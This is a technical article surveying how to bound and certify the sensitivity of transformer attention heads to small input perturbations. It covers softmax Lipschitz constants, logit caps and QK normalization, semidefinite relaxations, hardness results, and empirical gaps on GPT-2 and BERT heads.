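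Finding θ exactly is hard for long inputs because it requires searching for a group of tokens whose weights sum as closely as possible to one half. For large inputs, Emadi uses a greedy search, which gives a lower bound on θ, but a certificate needs an upper bound. It can always use 1, or it can use 0.36 if the certifier can prove that one token keeps at least 90% of the weight throughout the perturbation set.

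A dominant token makes the softmax insensitive, and a tight bound on the logits prevents any token from dominating. If the logits of ten keys differ by at most 2, no token can hold more than 45% of the weight. Emadi proves that θ is at least 1 minus the square of the largest weight, so here θ is at least 0.79.

### Bounds for a whole head

Emadi combines these steps into a bound for multi-head attention on all inputs whose tokens have an RMS of at most r:

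‖W_O‖ · Σ_h ( ‖W_V‖ + (2·d_model·r² / (τ·√d_h)) · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_V‖ )

The sum runs over the heads, W_V is a head's value matrix, and W_O is the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. The first term accounts for changes in the values with the attention weights fixed, and the second accounts for changes in the weights. The factor of 2 comes from the fact that both the query and the key can change. The bound measures changes by the token that changes most.

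For one head with 4,096 entries per token, a head width of 128, spectral norms of 1, r = 1 and τ = 1, the second term is 724 and the total is 725. The 724 is twice 362, the logit bound that spectral norm limits gave for the same dimensions. With unit temperature, the constant for one head is in general:

‖W_O‖ · ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2B)

B must be the bound computed from the weight norms, because the formula holds only when the same product of norms limits both the logits and their slope. A soft cap of 50 therefore can't be substituted for B to get 101.

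QK normalization changes the bound on the head's slope in line with the logit slopes above. The bound falls from 725 to 24 when all queries and keys have length 64, but rises from 12 to 1,449 when they have length 1.

All of these numbers refer to changes in the normalized token vectors. If the perturbation comes before the normalization layer, the slope of that layer multiplies these numbers. This factor is at worst max|γ|/√ε, which turns 725 into 725,000 for unit gains and an ε of one millionth. If every token in the perturbation set has a standard deviation of at least 1, the factor for LayerNorm is at most max|γ|, and the bound stays at 725 for unit gains. *How Smooth Is Attention?* points out that RMS normalization followed by attention is equivalent to projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled matrices, and proposes using its bound with radius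 1. That bound covers changes on the sphere, but for changes before the projection, one also has to divide it by the length of the token.

*LipsFormer* proves a Lipschitz bound, but the bound is too large to be useful. For 100 tokens, weight norms of 1, an ε of one millionth and logits between −10 and 10, it comes to 200 million. Nair's improved softmax constant reduces this to 101 million. Emadi's method gives at most 210,000 for the same head, even after conversion to the Frobenius norm, so much of the *LipsFormer* figure comes from loose steps in the proof. Even in the smaller bound, ε contributes a factor of 1,000, which is far too large for most certificates.

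### Local bounds compared

*How Smooth Is Attention?* bounds the slope of one head on all inputs of n tokens with length at most ρ, measuring changes in the Frobenius norm:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · ρ⁴ · (4n + 1) + n )

The matrix A combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by √d_h. For the head above with 1,000 tokens, this bound is about 39,700. Emadi's bound of 725 becomes 22,900 when converted to the Frobenius norm, so it is tighter for this head.

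Neither is close to the known lower limits. The paper also proves that the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 when the value matrix is the identity and n isn't too large. Real text in GPT-2 and BERT meets the condition on n. For 1,000 tokens, this lower limit is only about 16. So the growth with √n is correct, but the dependence on the length of the token vectors could be much too pessimistic. The paper shows that for very long token vectors, the slope stays below a multiple of √n that no longer depends on their length, except for a set of special configurations with zero volume. Kim and colleagues' example must be one of these exceptions, since its slope keeps growing as the token vectors get longer.

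Yudin and colleagues bound the slope at one given input instead:

‖W_V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · max over rows of the Euclidean softmax slope )

P is the matrix of attention weights and X is the matrix of token vectors, both measured by spectral norm. The bound depends strongly on how the tokens are arranged. If the 1,000 tokens are orthogonal, ‖X‖² is 4,096 and the bound is at most 394. If they are all identical, ‖X‖² is a thousand times larger, but attention is uniform and the softmax slope is 0.001, so the bound is 725.

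The true slope for identical tokens is at most 1. All the values are equal, so changes in the attention weights don't affect the output. Kim and colleagues' formula reflects this because it contains the variance of the tokens, which is zero here, whereas Yudin and colleagues' bound contains the tokens' size. In an appendix, Yudin and colleagues show that a modified version of their bound improves on the one in *How Smooth Is Attention?* by a constant factor.

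The certifier has to find the largest value of the bound over the whole perturbation set, including the largest softmax slope any input in the set can produce, because the slope at one input doesn't certify the inputs around it.

In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) directly bound how much the attention output can change between the actual input and each perturbed one, instead of using a Lipschitz constant. A certificate needs only this comparison, whereas a local Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs in a set. Their bound adds the effect of changed values under the original attention weights to the effect of changed weights. They compute the exact worst case for the first effect. Their bound on the second uses a softmax constant of 1, so replacing that constant with 1/2 would halve that part.

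Havens and colleagues found that the first part, which holds the attention weights fixed, dominates in the vision transformers they studied. Bounding the logits doesn't affect this part, so for heads like these it can improve only the smaller part of the certificate.

### A quadratic constraint for bounded logits

The slopes of the softmax also lead to a quadratic constraint. Compare two logit vectors for the same query. Let w be the change in the weights, and let u be the change in the logits after subtracting its mean, which doesn't affect the softmax. With the temperature already included in the logits, a result that Nair states with the sharper constant is:

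w · u ≥ 2 · ‖w‖²

This holds for all logits, bounded or not. When the query in the three-token example doubles, the left side is 0.28 and the right side is 0.12.

If both logit vectors have a spread of at most R, there is a stronger version. The change in the weights equals an average of the softmax's slope matrices, taken along the line between the two logit vectors, multiplied by the change in the logits. If every such matrix stretches vectors that sum to zero by at least m and at most M, then:

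(w − m·u) · (M·u − w) ≥ 0

Yudin and colleagues prove that the smallest slope on these vectors is at least the smallest attention weight. With n keys and a spread of R, the smallest weight is lowest when one logit lies R below all the others, so one can take:

m = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^R)

Their bound with the two largest weights also yields the upper slope. It is highest when two tokens share the top logit and all the others lie R below:

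M = 1 / (2 + (n − 2)·e^(−R))

The table gives the values of both for logit bounds of 1, 11.3 and 50 (Gemma 2's cap), using the largest spread each bound allows.

| Logit bound | Spread R | Keys | Lower slope m | Upper slope M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.0148 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0073 |
| 11.3 | 22.6 | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.500 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.500 |

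A logit bound of 1 makes the constraint much stronger than it is for unbounded logits. At 1,000 keys, the upper slope is almost 70 times smaller. With headwise QK normalization and unit gains, the upper slope is still one half, and the lower slope is positive in theory but far below the precision at which semidefinite solvers normally work. A certifier gains nothing from this constraint at the logit bounds of most models with QK normalization. It could still gain if the actual logits stay closer together than the bound allows. If they never spread by more than 2 for a given perturbation set, the values for R = 2 apply, whatever bound the architecture guarantees.

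The lower slope m is also close to the best possible. For R = 2 and ten keys, if nine logits are equal and the tenth is 2 lower, the actual slope is 0.0162, so no valid m can exceed 0.0162.

A certifier can describe the other steps of a normalized head in the same way. Under RMS normalization with unit gains, the normalized query q̂ satisfies q̂ · q̂ < d_h, and for any two queries:

Δq̂ · (Δq − √ε · Δq̂) ≥ 0

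Here Δ is the change from one query to the other. The logit q̂ · k̂/√d_h and the weighted average of the values are each products of two variables, so they are already quadratic.

A limited literature search found no published quadratic constraint for attention with normalized queries and keys, though one may exist. The closest results are Nair's inequality for the softmax alone and Ataei's conic relaxation for standard attention. Ataei bounds the exponential in the softmax from below with an exponential cone, a convex set that makes this bound exact, and from above with a straight line between two points on the curve. A positive semidefinite matrix links the products of queries, keys, weights and values, which separate bounds for each step would treat as independent.

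## How tight a certificate can be for a given logit width

How tight a certificate can be depends on the logit width Δ, the most any single logit can change within the perturbation radius. A logit bound B guarantees only that Δ ≤ 2B, so a head with a bound of 50 can have a width of 0.01 for a tiny perturbation and nearly 100 for a large one.

Ataei worked out how the tightness of certificates for a single head depends on Δ. The certifier starts with a certified interval for each logit. Suppose each token vector has a length of at most L and can move by a distance of at most ρ. For ordinary dot-product attention, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives:

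Δ ≤ (2/√d_h) · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ · (2Lρ + ρ²)

For small perturbations, this limit is proportional to ρ. Halving the temperature doubles the limit. Ataei gets narrower intervals by solving a small semidefinite program for each logit.

### From logits to attention weights

The lowest possible weight of a token comes from putting its own logit at the bottom of its interval and all the others at the top:

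lowest a_j = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(top_l − bottom_j))

The sum runs over all tokens l other than j. Swapping the upper and lower ends of the intervals gives the highest possible weight. Suppose, for example, that two tokens have intervals with the same midpoint and width.

| Logit width Δ | Lowest weight of either token | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 99.9999998% |

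For a logit width of Δ, no token's weight can differ from its midpoint value by more than a factor of e^Δ, however many tokens there are. The bounds on the weights are quite tight at a width of 0.1 and practically uninformative at 20.

The certifier then has to turn these intervals into a bound on the output. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes this bound exactly when the values are fixed and each logit can move independently within its interval. Raising a token's logit raises the output if the token's value is above the current output, and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when the tokens with high values have their logits at the top of their intervals and the rest have theirs at the bottom. After sorting n tokens by value, the certifier only has to try n + 1 places to divide the two groups. On a small classifier that tells handwritten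 zeros from ones, using the exact bound raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20% to 78% at one perturbation size.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no valid certificate using only the values and the logit intervals can be tighter. The certificate of 6.11 for the three-token head in the first section uses only these, so a tighter one has to account for how the query moves the three logits together.

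### The first-order certificate

In most perturbations the values move too. Ataei's simpler certificate gives every token the highest value it can reach, then finds the attention weights that maximize the weighted average. The weights must stay in their intervals and sum to 1, and their total difference from the midpoint weights can't exceed Δ/2. An exact method starts from the midpoint weights and shifts weight from the tokens with the lowest values to those with the highest until it reaches one of the limits. Once the intervals are known, this takes 1.4 seconds for a million tokens.

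The gap of this certificate is at most:

Δ · V

The certificate's bound exceeds the true worst case by at most Δ·V, where Δ is the logit width and V is half the difference between the largest and smallest values that any token can have. The proof uses the actual input in which every token has its highest value. Each of its logits is within Δ/2 of the midpoint, so its attention weights differ from the midpoint weights by at most Δ/2 in total. The certificate's weights also differ from the midpoint weights by at most Δ/2, so the two sets of weights differ by at most Δ, which changes the output by at most Δ·V. The same limit applies to the gap between the certificate's bound and the true worst case, because the true worst case is at least as large as the output for this input.

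For the three-token head, Δ is 0.14 and V is 10, so the guarantee allows a gap of 1.4. The certificate is 6.13, only about 0.19 above the true worst case.

Ataei calls this a first-order certificate because its gap shrinks in proportion to the perturbation radius. The range of outputs the perturbation can produce also shrinks in proportion to the radius, so the gap relative to that range may never vanish.

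A two-token head adapted from one of Ataei's examples shows how this happens. Token 2 has a logit and a value of 0. Token 1 can move along a line by a distance t between −0.1 and 0.1, and has a logit of t/2 and a value of 1 − 2t. The true worst case is an output of 0.585 at t = −0.1, where token 1 has its highest value, 1.2, but its lowest weight, 48.7%. The certificate multiplies 1.2 by the highest possible weight, 51.2%, and gives 0.615, although no input produces both. The gap is 17% of the output range. As the allowed movement shrinks, this share approaches one seventh instead of zero.

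No calculation that uses only the logit intervals and value ranges can give this head a valid bound below 0.615. Suppose a second head has the same intervals and ranges, but its token can move in two directions, one of which changes only the logit and the other only the value. The true worst case for that head is 0.615. The calculation has the same inputs for both heads, so it must give both the same bound, which has to be at least 0.615 to be valid for the second.

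### The second-order certificate

A tighter certificate has to account for which weights can occur together with which values. Ataei's conic relaxation, from the previous section, does this by treating products, such as a token's attention weight times its movement, as variables, so that the logits and the output are both linear in the variables. In the example with the line, the relaxation recovers the true worst case to within solver precision.

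Some error generally remains because the relaxation allows each weight to lie anywhere between the exponential curve and the straight line that bounds it from above. Over a short interval the curve is almost straight, and the largest gap between it and the line is roughly proportional to the square of the interval's length. For the two tokens in the table above, this gap is 0.0006 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.057 at Δ = 1, so a tenfold increase in width makes it about 90 times larger. At Δ = 20 the gap is 0.80, which makes the bound nearly useless because the weight can't exceed 1.

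Two other errors come from products that the relaxation doesn't fully pin down. One is the product of the query's movement and a key's movement, and the other is the product of a change in a weight and a change in a value. Both factors shrink with the radius in each case, so these errors also shrink with its square. The full guarantee is:

gap ≤ V · ((1 + η/2) · Δ² · e^Δ + η) + ν · sinh Δ

Here η is the most that the product of query and key movements can add to a logit, and ν is the most that any token's value can move from its starting point. If the tolerated gap becomes 100 times smaller, this certificate meets it at a radius about 10 times smaller, while a first-order certificate needs a radius about 100 times smaller.

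If η and ν are negligible, the guarantee is about 0.011·V at Δ = 0.1, compared with 0.1·V for the first-order certificate. At Δ = 1 it is 2.7·V, which is uninformative because the output can't vary by more than 2·V anyway. The relaxation itself is never looser than the first-order certificate, but above a width of about 0.57 the formula Δ·V gives a better guarantee.

These formulas are often pessimistic because they treat all tokens alike. If the relaxation gives a token too much weight, it takes that weight from the others, so the certificate rises only if the token's value is above the average output. Ataei therefore also gives a more detailed bound that weights each token's error by how far its value can exceed the output. A certifier can calculate this bound before deciding whether to solve the compute-intensive semidefinite program.

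On small synthetic heads, the gap of the relaxation grew with the radius to a power between 2.00 and 2.02, close to the predicted 2. Ataei also tried a version with a weaker limit on the variance of each attention weight, and the power fell to between 1.10 and 1.35. On random heads with three keys, the full relaxation was 125 times tighter than the first-order certificate when the logarithms of the attention weights could move by at most 0.05. The advantage fell to a factor of six at a width of 1 and 1.6 at a width of 8. (This width can be up to twice Δ.)

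A finer analysis cannot improve the power of 2 for this relaxation. If a token can move in a disc, with its logit changing along one axis and its value along the other, the gap shrinks with the square of the radius and no faster.

### Why wide logits are hard to certify

Better relaxations can't solve the problem completely either, because finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. Ataei proved hardness for a head with only two tokens, one of which is the query, when both can move in boxes, meaning that each entry of a token's vector varies independently within its own interval.

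The proof turns the maximum cut problem into an attention head. The problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Alon and Naor, in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck’s Inequality*, represent a graph by a matrix with one column per vertex and two rows per edge. The first row has 1 in the column for one end of the edge, −1 in the column for the other and zeros elsewhere, and the second row is the negative of the first.

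Ataei puts this matrix into the head's query and key weights. The first token's entries correspond to vertices, and each is 1 or −1 depending on the vertex's group. Entries in between are allowed but never give a larger maximum. Multiplying a row by these entries gives 2 or −2 if the row's edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The query has one entry per row, and its signs can be set to make every contribution positive, so the two rows for each cut edge add 4 in total. The weights are scaled so that this sum is divided by the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries, which is four times the number of edges. The largest logit therefore equals the largest share of edges that any division into two groups can cut.

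The query's own logit is 0. If the first token has value 1 and the query has value 0, the output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises with the first token's logit s. For a triangle, the best division of the vertices cuts two of the three edges, so the largest logit is 2/3 and the worst-case output is 0.66. For a large graph, finding the worst-case output means finding the maximum cut.

Certification is therefore hard because the query and key jointly determine the logit, not because of the softmax. If the logits could vary independently, sorting would solve the problem.

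Approximation is also hard for heads in which the logit between the two tokens ranges over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. Ataei shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always give a certificate for these heads whose gap is at most 1/200 of the output range. The argument builds on Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, which shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the maximum cut to a ratio better than 16/17. In Ataei's heads, a gap of 1/200 of the range is less than 0.003. A certificate that accurate could be worked backward through the softmax to determine the largest logit to within 0.021 and the maximum cut to within 4%. Håstad's limit rules out any efficient algorithm whose estimate is always within about 6%.

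Ataei did not try to find the largest constant for which the proof works, so 1/200 doesn't measure how loose certificates have to be. A stronger proven limit on approximating maximum cut would allow a larger constant for attention. In August 2026, the open-problem page *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still listed that limit as 16/17, while the best known algorithm guarantees only 88% of the maximum.

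Both theorems concern the worst heads that one can construct, and a trained head may be much easier. They also depend on the tokens varying in boxes. If two tokens vary in balls centered at zero instead, and the values are fixed, the largest logit is a spectral norm times the two radii. The complexity for balls is still open when there are more keys or the values vary.

If the query can't move, the exact worst case is easy to compute. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

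e^(s_1) · (v_1 − λ) + … + e^(s_n) · (v_n − λ) > 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the certifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. The worst case is the λ at which this sum of maxima is zero, and a simple search finds it. For ten thousand keys in eight dimensions, the calculation took 115 seconds. The fixed-query assumption suits the first layer of a model when only other tokens change. In later layers, the query usually changes too, because its position has received information from the changed tokens.

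The exact method for lists of substitutes, mentioned in the first section, solves this fixed-query problem once for each candidate query.

| What can vary | Exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Logits, independently within intervals; values fixed | Easy, by sorting |
| Keys and values in boxes or ellipsoids; query fixed | Efficient, by a search over λ |
| All tokens, each from a list | Efficient, one search per candidate query |
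| Query and one key in boxes | NP-hard, and hard to approximate at widths of 1.12 to 2 |
| Query and keys in balls | Complexity unsettled in general |

### What a cap changes

Logit bounds of 11, 50 and 100 allow widths of up to 22, 100 and 200, far above the 1.12 at which the hardness of approximation starts. Even a bound of 1 doesn't avoid the hardness result, because the proof uses only logits between −1 and 1. To keep the width below 1.12 for every perturbation, the bound B would have to be below 0.56. No token could then get more than about three times the attention weight of another, and with 1,000 tokens, no weight could exceed 0.3%.

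A soft cap doesn't make the exact problem easier either. The capped logit still rises with the original one, so the worst-case output in the construction still gives the maximum cut. QK normalization divides by the lengths of the query and key, which changes how the logit depends on the tokens, so the theorems don't cover it or show whether it makes certification easier.

For most practical bounds, then, the perturbation itself must be small enough to keep Δ small, and how small depends on how sensitive the logits are. For the head in the previous section's table of logit slopes, with queries and keys of length 64, Δ is guaranteed to stay below 1.12 only when the tokens move by less than 0.08% of their length. QK normalization with unit gains raises this limit to about 2.4%. With queries and keys of length 1, the limit is about 2.7% for the ordinary head and 0.04% for the normalized one.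 In GPT-2, which has no QK normalization, Ataei found that the regime of second-order accuracy ends when tokens move by about 0.4% of their length.

When Δ is too large, a certifier can split the interval of one logit in half, certify each half separately and use the larger result. Repeating this removes the errors that depend on the logit widths, but the number of cases can grow quickly. The product of query and key movements can still leave an error of up to η·V, though this error is zero if the query is fixed.

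### When one token dominates

A certificate can also be tight at a large Δ if one token keeps nearly all of the attention. Let γ be the margin by which the lowest possible logit of that token exceeds the highest possible logit of any other. With n tokens, the total weight of the others is at most

δ = (n − 1) · e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−γ))

and Ataei proved that the gap of the first-order certificate is then at most 4·δ·V. With 1,000 tokens and a margin of 10, the dominant token keeps at least 95.7% of the weight and the gap is at most 0.17·V. A margin of 15 reduces the gap to 0.0012·V. The logits can still move a great deal, as long as they don't come close to changing places.

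Ataei scaled up the logits of random synthetic heads. In half of them, one token came to hold more than 90% of the attention weight throughout the perturbation set, and the first-order certificate became almost exact. In the other half, several tokens continued to share the attention weight.

Separate intervals can understate the margin, because a change in the query often moves several logits together. In the three-token head, the first logit is at least 1.93 and the second is at most 1.05, which gives a margin of 0.88, but the difference between them never falls below 0.95. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds such differences directly. If the top token's logit provably stays above every other logit, its attention weight also stays the largest, so the certifier doesn't have to analyze the softmax. For one GPT-2 head, this check succeeded on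 95% of 60 prompts when each vector entry could move by 0.001, and on none at 0.002.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) first proves that the top token in each row of attention scores stays the same. A token can stay on top with only slightly more weight than the others, so this result alone is a weak constraint on the output. The paper then uses the softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 to bound how far the attention output can move.

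Ataei combines the two favorable cases into a design rule. A head can be certified to within a tolerance ε in either of these situations:

- Δ is at most a fixed fraction of √(ε/V), and the remaining terms in the second-order guarantee add up to less than ε/2.
- One token dominates by a margin of at least log(4·(n − 1)·V/ε).

Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the full range of values, or 0.02·V. The first condition then requires a width of at most about 0.095. With 1,000 tokens, the second requires a margin of at least 12.2.

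A logit bound of B limits this margin to 2B, so the dominant-token condition can hold only if B is at least 6.1. QK normalization with unit gains and a head width of 128 allows margins of up to 22.6, which is enough. A bound of 1 is too small because it limits the margin to 2 and the weight of any one of the 1,000 tokens to 0.7%. But meeting the condition on Δ for every perturbation would require B to be below 0.05, so no single logit bound can both guarantee a small width and allow a dominant token.

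A loose soft cap can also shrink a margin. If the top logit is at least 60 and all the others are at most 40, the margin is at least 20. A cap of 50, as in Gemma 2, changes these bounds to 41.7 and 33.2, reducing the guaranteed margin to 8.5. With 1,000 tokens, the top token's guaranteed attention weight falls from almost 100% to 83%.

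## Certificates computed on trained attention heads

A head is easy to certify if its logits barely move or if one token keeps nearly all of the attention. Ataei checked how often trained heads meet these conditions in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each.

### Gaps on GPT-2

Ataei ran the model on five ordinary sentences of 19 to 22 tokens and certified all 144 heads on each. Every normalized token vector that a head could attend to, including the one that supplies the query, could move by a fixed percentage of its length. Each certificate bounded the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output.

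The table gives the median gap as a share of the output range. A case is one head on one sentence, at one query position and one radius.

| Movement of each token | Cases | Second-order certificate | First-order certificate | Cases where the second-order gap is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720 | 0.9% | 20.5% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 720 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 720 | 4.8% | 23.3% | 88% |
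| 1% | 2,160 | 13.5% | 32.2% | 37% |
| 2% | 2,160 | 21.2% | 34.9% | 24% |

The two certificates behave as the theory predicts. For small movements, doubling the radius roughly doubles the second-order gap as a share of the output range, while the first-order gap stays near 20%.

Part of the jump between 0.5% and 1% comes from adding query tokens. Ataei used only the fifth token of each sentence as the query up to 0.5%, then added the ninth and thirteenth in the last two rows. For the fifth token alone, the median gap at 1% is 9.8%.

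The well-behaved regime ends at a movement of about 0.4%, where the certified range of at least one attention weight typically spans a factor of 2.7. At a movement of 1%, this factor was between 2.7 and about 3,000 in 94% of cases. Every method that Ataei tried on synthetic heads was loose when the factor was between those values.

A gap of 13.5% can still be good enough for some purposes. At a movement of 1%, the median gap is 3% of the difference between the largest and smallest values the head reads. That is accurate enough to show that the output stays far from a distant threshold, but not to measure the perturbation's effect precisely.

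More computation also narrows the gap. For one sentence, Ataei split the logit intervals and solved up to 24 semidefinite programs per head, which reduced the median gap at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%.

All of these gaps compare the certificate with the worst output that a search found. If the search missed a worse output, the true gap is smaller than reported. Ataei tested the search by fixing the query, which makes the exact worst case computable. The search came very close to that worst case in all 2,880 cases used for the comparison. With a fixed query, the median gap of the second-order certificate was 0.4% at a movement of 0.2% and 4.8% at 2%, although one case reached 28%.

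### Dominant tokens are rare

Ataei could certify a dominant token in only two of the 6,480 cases, so in GPT-2 a tight certificate nearly always depends on keeping the logit widths small. Concentrated attention still helps without a certified dominant token, because most of the relaxation's error falls on tokens with little weight and low values, which can't raise the output much.

Emadi trained three models on web text for 2,000 updates to measure how attention concentrates during training. Each model had 774 million parameters and the GPT-2 design, with normalization before each attention layer. In samples from the first, middle and last layers, the average weight of the top token rose from 1.0% to 17.4%. Normalized entropy, which is 1 when attention is uniform, fell from 0.987 to 0.726.

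The softmax did not become less sensitive for the typical query. The median of θ, which measures how evenly attention can be split, stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer, close to the maximum of 1. When the top weight is 17%, the other tokens can still be divided in many ways so that each side has nearly half of the total.

Emadi's estimate of θ was lower for a minority of queries. In the middle layer, its fifth percentile fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, and the largest attention weights of these queries approached 0.9.

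Emadi calls these estimates certificates, but they are lower bounds on θ, so they can only prove that the softmax is sensitive. The runs covered only 131 million tokens, so they don't show how concentrated attention becomes in a fully trained model. At this early stage, θ was already near its maximum for most queries, so a logit bound that prevented further concentration would hardly have made the softmax more sensitive for them.

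### Comparison with linear bound propagation

Earlier transformer verifiers mostly work through the network one operation at a time. Shi and colleagues (2020) used linear bounds for this, and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes, which are sets built by adding line segments. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continues this work for standard softmax attention and looks for the largest radius at which a prediction provably stays the same. The exact softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi is also part of a verifier of this kind.

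Ataei compared the second-order certificate with three widely used methods. Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the calculation. CROWN encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these functions into a bound on the output. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the linear functions to tighten the bound. All cases below use the fifth token as the query, and the figures are median gaps as a share of the output range.

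| Query | Movement | Interval bounds | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Moving | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Moving | 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| Moving | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

Interval bounds were useless even at the smallest radius. The second-order certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and its advantage grew with the radius when the query was allowed to vary. At a radius of 1%, CROWN's typical error was more than twice the output range.

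Ataei explains this with a theorem about methods that bound one operation at a time. On the curved part of a calculation, these methods add up the worst case of each operation, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. Better slopes can't remove this error for a single layer of operations. In line with this, running α-CROWN for 500 rounds instead of 20 changed its typical gap relative to the second-order certificate's by less than 0.1%.

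The second-order certificate is much slower than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, and α-CROWN, which took 0.2 to 0.7. With a moving query, its semidefinite program took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token, 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth. At 382 seconds per head, certifying all 144 heads for one 13-token input and one radius takes about 15 hours on the workstation Ataei used. A relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens would keep the theoretical guarantee, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

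The first-order certificate is a useful fast alternative at larger radii. When the query moved by 0.5%, its median gap was 23%, and at 1% it was 27%, both far below CROWN's. At 0.1%, CROWN was the better fast method.

Numerical errors can also invalidate a certificate. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the solver's answer was lower than an output the head could produce. Ataei therefore calculates a bound that is valid even if the solver's solution is inaccurate, and adds an allowance for rounding. The allowance is generous, but it isn't formally proven to cover every rounding error.

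### From one head to several layers

A certificate for one head doesn't bound the behavior of a whole network, because small errors in one layer can grow in the next. To measure part of this problem, Ataei replaced a GPT-2 block (attention followed by a small feed-forward network) with its linear approximation at the actual input, then examined how much the difference between the two could affect a head in the next block. The theory predicts that one-operation-at-a-time methods overestimate this effect by a median factor of 140. For movements of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was between 1.3 and 2.3 times the predicted size.

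Zhang and colleagues certified attention in deeper layers, checking whether the token with the highest attention weight stays the same when every entry of every token embedding can change by a small amount. Besides GPT-2 small, they tested GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, and BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters that they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

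The method describes the reachable vectors with polynomials, which keeps the products of queries and keys exact. For later layers, it approximates all the preceding layers with a linear function plus an error term. The search column in the table gives the share of cases in which an attack failed to change the top token. The true share of stable cases is at most this number, so no valid certificate can exceed it.

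| Model and layer | Movement of each entry | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | No change found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

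The rate for the first layer of GPT-2 small is close to the best possible. This is consistent with dominant tokens being rare in Ataei's study, because a token can keep the highest weight even when the separate logit intervals overlap. The perturbations also differ, since Zhang and colleagues move the embeddings before normalization.

The results for later layers are not strict certificates, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error term from sampled inputs and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, their method certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then changed. They raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2's next-token predictions, and they found no further errors in 450 attack tests on the outputs of GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. That is good evidence, but raising a factor until the known counterexamples disappear doesn't prove that none remain. They also derive an error term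 that needs no sampling, but on a small synthetic model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

With the higher factor, they certified that GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same for 49 of 50 inputs when each entry can move by up to 0.0005, for 46 at 0.001 and for 20 at 0.002. Attacks failed to change the prediction on 50, 48 and 45 of the 50 inputs, respectively.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues can't be correct as stated. For the first layer of GPT-2 small, they report certifying that a chosen token keeps at least 20% of the attention in 95.4% of cases at a movement of 0.001, but their own attacks left only 89.0% of cases intact. If both numbers refer to the same cases and threshold, at least 6.4% of the cases have both a certificate and a counterexample. This suggests an error in either the certificates or the comparison, although Zhang and colleagues present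 the higher number as an advantage of their method.

The certified movements are also much smaller than the change from one word to another. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, the two most similar tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. A movement of 0.002 is 7% of the first distance and 2% of the second, so the certified sets contain no other word.

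Zhang and colleagues tested changes closer to those in real text, using a set that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence and all the mixtures of their vectors. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, they could certify the top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head, depending on the sentence, and in 0% to 57% for the other. The earlier test with small movements had shown no difference between these heads.

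### Heads with QK normalization

GPT-2 doesn't use QK normalization, and a limited literature search found no certificate computed on a trained model that does. The closest result is Qi and colleagues' bound for LipsFormer, which normalizes the values as well as the queries and keys. If each residual branch is scaled by one over the number of branches, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch, so even a κ of 20 gives a bound of about 485 million.

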